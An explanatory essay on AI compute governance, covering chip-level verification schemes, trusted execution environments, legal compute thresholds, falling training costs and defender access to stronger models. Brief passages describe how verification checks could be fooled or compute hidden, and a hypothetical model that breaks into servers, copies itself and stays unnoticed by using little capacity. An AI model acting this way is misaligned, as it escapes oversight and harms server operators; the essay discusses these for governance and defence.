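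Hardware-enabled mechanisms are already common in consumer goods. An iPhone runs only software Apple has approved, and some HP printers won't work with other companies' ink. The example closest to AI is a limit Nvidia put on its gaming cards in 2021. People were buying the cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and gamers could not get them. Ethereum mining reads memory in a distinctive pattern, so Nvidia wrote firmware that detected the pattern and slowed the card down. This worked for a while, but people eventually bypassed it.

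Heim drew two lessons. The first was that a chip can recognise a calculation if its designer knows exactly what to look for. Nvidia knew the mining algorithm, but nobody knows what AI models will look like in five years, and even small changes to a model alter how it uses memory. The second was that security is hard, and he thought policymakers were much too confident in hardware. If the United States sold China powerful chips with a lock on their use and the lock failed, China could use the chips without the restriction. He wanted designers to reuse tested security features and start early, because the iPhone had taken years to become as secure as it is.

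Heim was less interested in chips that slow down forbidden work than in chips that help their owners answer the question "Can you prove you did X?" He compared this to a country proving how many nuclear missiles it has. If the proof is mathematical, rivals can make an agreement without trusting each other. A failed proof also does less harm than a failed restriction, at least where inspectors can still visit and check.

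### Catching a Chinchilla

For the details, Heim referred listeners to Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit designed a system for checking whether anyone has broken an agreed rule on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

1. **The chip keeps a fingerprint.** A large model is spread over many chips, each holding some of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At random moments, the firmware copies the weights on its chip and computes a hash, a short code that in practice only those exact numbers would produce. The owner stores the copy, and the chip or a trusted server keeps the hash.
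2. **The developer keeps a transcript.** It contains the settings of the run, the training data in the order the model saw them, and the complete weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
3. **The inspector picks chips at random.** They confirm the serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The developer then has to produce a transcript that accounts for each one.
4. **The inspector recomputes part of the run.** Repeating all of it would cost as much as the original, so they take a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retrain from the first and see whether they arrive close to the second. An exact match is impossible because of small random variations in the hardware. The work takes place on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection, so the inspector never sees the data or the model.

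The system also needs a complete record of who owns the chips, which makes it dependent on a registry.

Shavit calculated how many chips an inspector would have to examine. Suppose a company owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s and the limit is about 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size, spread over a year, would occupy about 314 chips even at peak speed. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a probability q of about 0.003 of holding evidence. For a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, the inspector needs

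ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 770 inspections a year.

Fingerprints taken before a run passes the limit prove nothing, so the guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the limit. The number of inspections needed falls quickly as runs get bigger. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, the inspector would have to examine about a quarter of the chips, but for runs about 13 times larger, 60 inspections a year are enough. Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could watch for 10²⁵-FLOP runs among ten million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

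The fourth step is the weakest. Shavit built on an existing method, proof of learning, but other researchers had already shown that its checks could be fooled. He needed a stricter version, because a government might spend more on a convincing fake than on the training itself, and he left finding one to future work. A developer can partly address the problem by committing to its data and settings before the run starts. This suits training on a fixed collection of text, but it is much harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it goes. Developers have come to rely far more on reinforcement learning since 2023.

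### Proving that nothing happened

A developer needs one sound transcript to prove that it trained a certain model, but to prove that it trained nothing else, it also has to account for all its other chip-hours, as Heim had pointed out. Shavit had no straightforward way to tell from inside a chip whether it was training a model or doing some other heavy calculation. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from the logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that owners agreed to have monitored. He hoped governments could press owners to include more chips over time.

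Small gaps in accounting for compute matter because clusters are so large. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 1% of that capacity goes unaccounted for, it adds up to 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

### What engineers have designed and tested since

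O'Gara and colleagues reported on a workshop in August 2024 that brought together specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Besides location checks and proofs about training, the participants discussed chips that need a renewable licence to operate, and encrypted connections that would show which chips are working together. These connections could also cap how many chips work together, the kind of limit that Heim had not known how to specify. The participants identified problems that still needed research, including resistance to attackers with a state's resources, privacy, cost and the time needed to reach production.

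Petrie and Aarne's study, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned, gives more engineering detail. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, combine a "guarantee processor", which monitors an AI chip and checks its activity against agreed rules, with a sealed enclosure that protects the chip and processor from tampering. If the aim is only to verify past use, the enclosure has to show whether someone has opened it. If the owner is making a promise about future use, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently when someone breaks in. The rules can change, but only with the approval of parties named in advance, so that no single company or government could rewrite them.

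One promising version puts the guarantee processor in the network card, through which a chip exchanges data with the rest of the cluster. Inspectors would then not need to trust the inner workings of an Nvidia chip. Petrie and Aarne sketch how such cards could jointly count the FLOP in a training run, which would provide a verified figure instead of the upper limit inferred from a cloud bill.

They wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres then on order, but by their own estimates a version built into the chips could not meet that date. Manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to their designs, and older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the study appeared, the changeover would not have finished before the end of 2028. Adding parts to existing machines or updating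 their firmware would be quicker, but these versions would be easier to tamper with. The study has no measured costs, but Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an extra 1–2% would be acceptable in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations demand it and 20% with strong high-level support.

Trusted execution environments are much closer to practical use. These are protected areas of a processor that keep data hidden even from the machine's owner. The processor records a hash of the software it loads and signs the record with its own secret key, so someone elsewhere can check exactly which program started. Gloria Z, who wrote the post on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, notes that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use these environments to offer private AI services, and that Nvidia's H100 has a version too. An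 auditor could use the same check to confirm that a company runs only approved models, or that every request passes through a safety filter, without reading anyone's conversations. This is the best answer so far to Wiblin and Heim's worry about surveillance, and companies have a commercial reason to improve the technology. Purely mathematical proofs can also show that a given model produced a given answer, but they slow inference by several orders of magnitude.

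Researchers have demonstrated such protocols with a small model on an ordinary processor, but not yet with a frontier model in a working data centre. Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle is that outsiders cannot inspect the hardware. The signature is only as trustworthy as the company that put the key in the chip, usually AMD, Intel or Nvidia. All three are American, so China would have good reason to refuse a treaty that relied on them. Some security components, such as OpenTitan, have published designs, and a few of these are already in commercial products, but the factories that make them are largely closed to outsiders.

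These environments also do not solve the problem of the missing 1%, because the signed record describes only one protected program and not whatever else the chip is doing. Gloria Z suggests comparing the records with a data centre's power use and network traffic, and rerunning a random sample of the declared jobs, but is unsure how much detail the power and traffic readings could provide.

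## How long do compute thresholds work, and what comes after them?

A regulator can use registries, cloud records and chip logs to estimate how much compute went into a model, but someone still has to decide how much should trigger regulation. Heim wanted his two licences, one for the developer and one for the finished model, to apply only above a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold. He guessed this would cover fewer than 30 organisations.

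Heim admitted that requiring a licence to train a model was harder to argue for than requiring one to deploy it. Most people would be content to keep a dangerous model out of use. To forbid training, a government has to believe that the model would be dangerous even if nobody used it, because someone might steal it or it might start bribing people before its training ends. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently told Congress that he could support licences above a compute threshold, or perhaps above a capability threshold if someone could specify which capabilities were dangerous.

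### What lawmakers did with the idea

Lawmakers adopted the threshold and left out the licence.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | These duties began in August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
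| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same, but report within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Notify the government, share safety test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

None of these requires developers to ask permission before training. Both states impose their fullest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By August 2026, three states had passed frontier AI safety laws, according to ARI (2026), an American campaign group.

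A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. GPT-4 was the first to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Lawmakers have partly prepared for this. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

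### A crude filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, support using a compute threshold only as a first filter, with tests of the model used to decide which safeguards it needs. The filter has to use a measure that regulators can know before training starts and outsiders can check. Compute meets both requirements, while capability tests and user counts come too late. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a high threshold spares small companies.

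Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes it shortsighted to write numbers into law. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what thresholds are for. They agree that regulators should update thresholds, but the direction isn't obvious. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because models then need less compute to reach the same ability. Regulators may want to raise it if the models above it turn out to be harmless, or if small developers start to cross it. An expert group advising California's governor came to much the same view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary".

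Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, because the later stages usually added about 1% to the total. The EU counts the later stages as well. Heim and Koessler's choice is harder to defend now that developers put far more work into those stages. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the more capable model.

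*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes avoiding the problem by regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. Such a rule would still work if training methods changed, since a company that spends billions on AI is easy to identify however it divides up the work. But it would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. California's combination of compute and revenue thresholds has the same gap, and how much the gap matters depends on how fast training gets cheaper.

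### Ten halvings

Wiblin asked Heim when an individual could train GPT-4 for about $100,000. Altman had put the original cost at more than $100 million, so it had to fall by a factor of 1,000, or almost exactly ten halvings. Heim assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed every year and that better hardware halves the price of compute every two years. Together that makes one and a half halvings a year:

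log₂(1,000) / (1 + ½) ≈ 9.97 / 1.5 ≈ 6.6 years.

Heim said it would take seven to eight years before such an actor could afford a training run like GPT-4's. Someone with $1 million to spend would wait only 4.4 years if the run initially cost $100 million. Heim suspected that GPT-4's final training run had cost less than half that, and starting from $50 million shortens either wait by about eight months.

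He thought the real wait would be longer, and gave several reasons:

- The yearly halving came from computer vision, and nobody knew whether it applied to language models.
- Good ideas may get harder to find, although more people are looking for them.
- Memory improves more slowly than speed. Figures from 2023 in Heim's reading list, *Transformative AI and Compute*, have chip performance doubling every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1. Large models took up half a terabyte or more, and a chip held 40 to 80 gigabytes, so a home trainer would need many chips just to store one.
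- Leading developers had stopped publishing their algorithms.

Wiblin was unmoved, because exponential trends soon overcome obstacles of this kind. If training has to become four times cheaper than expected, the added delay is a little over a year. If a successor to GPT-4 costs ten times as much to train, the added delay is about two years. He concluded that governments could keep people from training such models by controlling compute for five to ten years. After that, they would have to police hardware much more heavily or accept that everyone could have such models.

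Researchers have since measured the rate for language models, and it is faster than Heim assumed. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a threefold gain a year from the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. It looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and puts recent gains at 16 to 60 times a year, depending on how one averages.

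Heim's figure for hardware has held up better. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds Nvidia's GB300 about 37 times more cost-effective than the P100 of 2016, a doubling roughly every 21 months. The table keeps his two-year doubling time for hardware and changes only the figure for algorithms.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Basis | Years until GPT-4 costs $100,000 | Counting from mid-2023 |
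|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Heim in 2023 | 6.6 | Early 2030 |
| 2.8× | Epoch AI | 5.0 | Mid-2028 |
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 4.8 | Spring 2028 |
| 4× | Amodei's guess | 4.0 | Mid-2027 |
| 16× | MIRI, low | 2.2 | Autumn 2025 |
| 60× | MIRI, high | 1.6 | Early 2025 |

DeepSeek's V3 offers a rough check. In December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4 came out, DeepSeek put the cost of renting chips for V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. Depending on whether GPT-4's run cost $50 million or $100 million, the price fell by a factor of 3.5 to 5 a year, and V3 was the better model. That is close to the drop expected from the threefold and fourfold rates combined with cheaper hardware.

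The 60-fold rate cannot have held for long. Three years at that rate would have cut the compute needed to match GPT-4 from 10²⁵ FLOP to less than 5 × 10¹⁹, which one H100 can perform in a day and a half. The $100 version of nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's teaching project from October 2025, uses about that much compute, and the resulting model is closer to GPT-2, from 2019. MIRI's figure is more plausible as a measure of how quickly imitators catch up soon after a leader shows that something is possible.

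Wiblin's five years now look more likely than his ten if progress stays smooth, though it may not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains to two changes: the switch to the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and a better balance between model size and data. It also finds much smaller gains for small training runs than for large ones, so people training models at home would benefit less.

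When the $100,000 model arrives, no existing threshold will cover it. At $2 an hour, $100,000 rents an H100 for 50,000 hours, enough for around 7 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Leading developers already train much larger models. They have not published what their 2026 training runs cost, but a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $700 million at the same rental price. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though much of that must have gone on serving customers.

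### Copying and longer thinking

The calculation assumes that people train their own models from scratch, which they rarely need to do. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. Wiblin explained that this is so cheap because the strong model has already extracted what matters from the internet. Heim's example was Alpaca, which a Stanford team made in 2023 for less than $600 by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on the output of an OpenAI model. He thought copies would come close to the original without surpassing it. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, but Alpaca would have fallen below that threshold too.

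Inference causes a different problem, because a "reasoning" model gives better answers when it runs for longer. Its owner can therefore make it more capable after training without adding to the training compute that thresholds count. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, finds this somewhat reassuring, because if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, only large clusters can produce them, and governments may already be watching those. But a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

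Anyone can also download open-weight models. In July 2024 Meta released one, Llama 3.1, which was about as capable as GPT-4 and had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The public therefore had GPT-4's abilities 16 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, without waiting for ten halvings. A compute threshold would have easily identified Llama 3.1, but the laws that use one don't forbid the release. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best models' performance reaches consumer hardware within a year, a much shorter period than Heim and Wiblin were calculating.

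### Measuring the model instead

If FLOP are becoming a worse guide to ability, regulators could try to measure ability directly. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

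Using perplexity would fix one fault of compute thresholds, because a better algorithm lowers perplexity even when the FLOP stay the same. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which improves models in ways that perplexity doesn't capture. Heim and Koessler's pre-training count misses those improvements too. Perplexity is also available later than a compute count, because it can't be measured until there is a model.

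The US government has begun holding back models without any published measure, as Lawfare describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order in June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria", and The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about the framework.

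This is close to Heim's second licence, for deployment, but without the test he had in mind. A company planning a training run can calculate in advance whether it will pass 10²⁶ FLOP, but it has no way to know whether officials will object to the resulting model.

### When everyone can train one

All these measures focus on the leaders, and Heim thought this would remain worthwhile after others caught up. He took his reasoning from a paper on data efficiency by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, which he told listeners to read with "compute" in place of "data". Five months later, he and two coauthors published the compute version as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

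"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" writes a model's performance as p = fₐ(fₕ(i)), where i is the money invested, fₕ converts money into compute, and fₐ converts compute into performance. Both functions improve over time. As they do, reaching a given level of performance takes less money, so more people can reach it (the access effect). The same investment also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders get better models too (the performance effect). By the time a small company can reach a dangerous ability, the leaders will have had it for some time and will usually have moved beyond it. In practice, the leaders also increase their spending faster than anyone else, which widens the gap.

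Leading developers lose some of their advantage if performance hits a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody has gained much from a better one since. Heim stressed the opposite case in the interview: a self-driving car that is 98% reliable can't be used, so the last few percentage points of reliability are worth more than all the others. Leaders who hold back for safety would also let others catch up. Some dangerous tools never needed much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar programs could help someone design a biological weapon.

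### Better models for the defenders

If the leaders stay ahead, their models could protect everyone else from the models that spread. Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that watch the internet and strike whenever someone starts to misuse a weaker system. It was the only lasting answer he could see, and it frightened him. Such systems would fight in microseconds. Humans would be "obsolete, pathetic flesh bags", he said, and police who had to hold a meeting first would lose before they understood what was happening. People would therefore have to let software attack on its own, which is about the most dangerous use of AI there is.

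Heim did not think this was bound to happen. Defence might be more manual than Wiblin feared. Defenders might also face few attackers, because most people don't want to do harm, just as most people who could buy a gun don't shoot anyone. He conceded that some kinds of attack give the attacker a large advantage and that the world was not on track to prepare.

On computer security, Wiblin described a model that breaks into servers, uses them to run more copies of itself and keeps finding new ways in. Heim expected data centres to notice, because most of their capacity is already in use and the intruder would displace paying customers' work. Hackers mining cryptocurrency on home computers had avoided notice by taking only 20% of the processor. Heim preferred to deal with the danger before release. His colleague Markus Anderljung had suggested that a developer should warn society about the security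 holes its new model could exploit, and release the model only after they had been fixed. Wiblin wanted a fixed deadline, perhaps one month or six. Heim wanted more time than that, and for governments to have the right to block the release. Wiblin also pointed out that defenders have to patch every hole because an attacker needs only one, and that there may not be enough system administrators in the world to do it.

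By late 2026 there was some evidence on how much time defenders get. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed ones. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The lead is somewhat longer when companies' unreleased models are counted, but a state that steals a model doesn't have to wait at all. Six months is at the top of the range Wiblin suggested for patching, and it is much shorter than the years of preparation that Heim hoped compute governance would provide.

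Anthropic now gives some defenders better access than it gives the public. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This puts Heim's hope into practice, but it depends on Fable's safeguards, since anyone who gets past them has much the same tool as the defenders.

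Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical holes in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers with AI would be faster than the repairs, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation. The defenders won the race this time, with people still making the decisions over days. But Wiblin was right about the bottleneck, because finding the holes was quicker than getting every website to install the fixes.

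Heim took the argument beyond software in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), written with Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and Anderljung. They argue that as more developers become able to build a given model (the access effect), controlling who has it becomes harder and blocks more good uses along with the bad, so society should also reduce the damage that a widely available ability can do. They group measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For a cyberattack on a hospital, this could mean deterring the attacker, patching the network and keeping backups. In biology, where a better model may not find a cure for what a weaker one helped to design, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, neither of which requires knowing which model an attacker used.

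Barnett, who works at MIRI, wants governments to ban training above a threshold rather than rely on adaptation. He would also restrict the research that makes training cheaper, so that the threshold stays meaningful. He wants this in place before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors could interview researchers about their work, and a secret programme might struggle to recruit unnoticed because few people can advance the frontier. But Barnett concedes that restrictions on research would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research.
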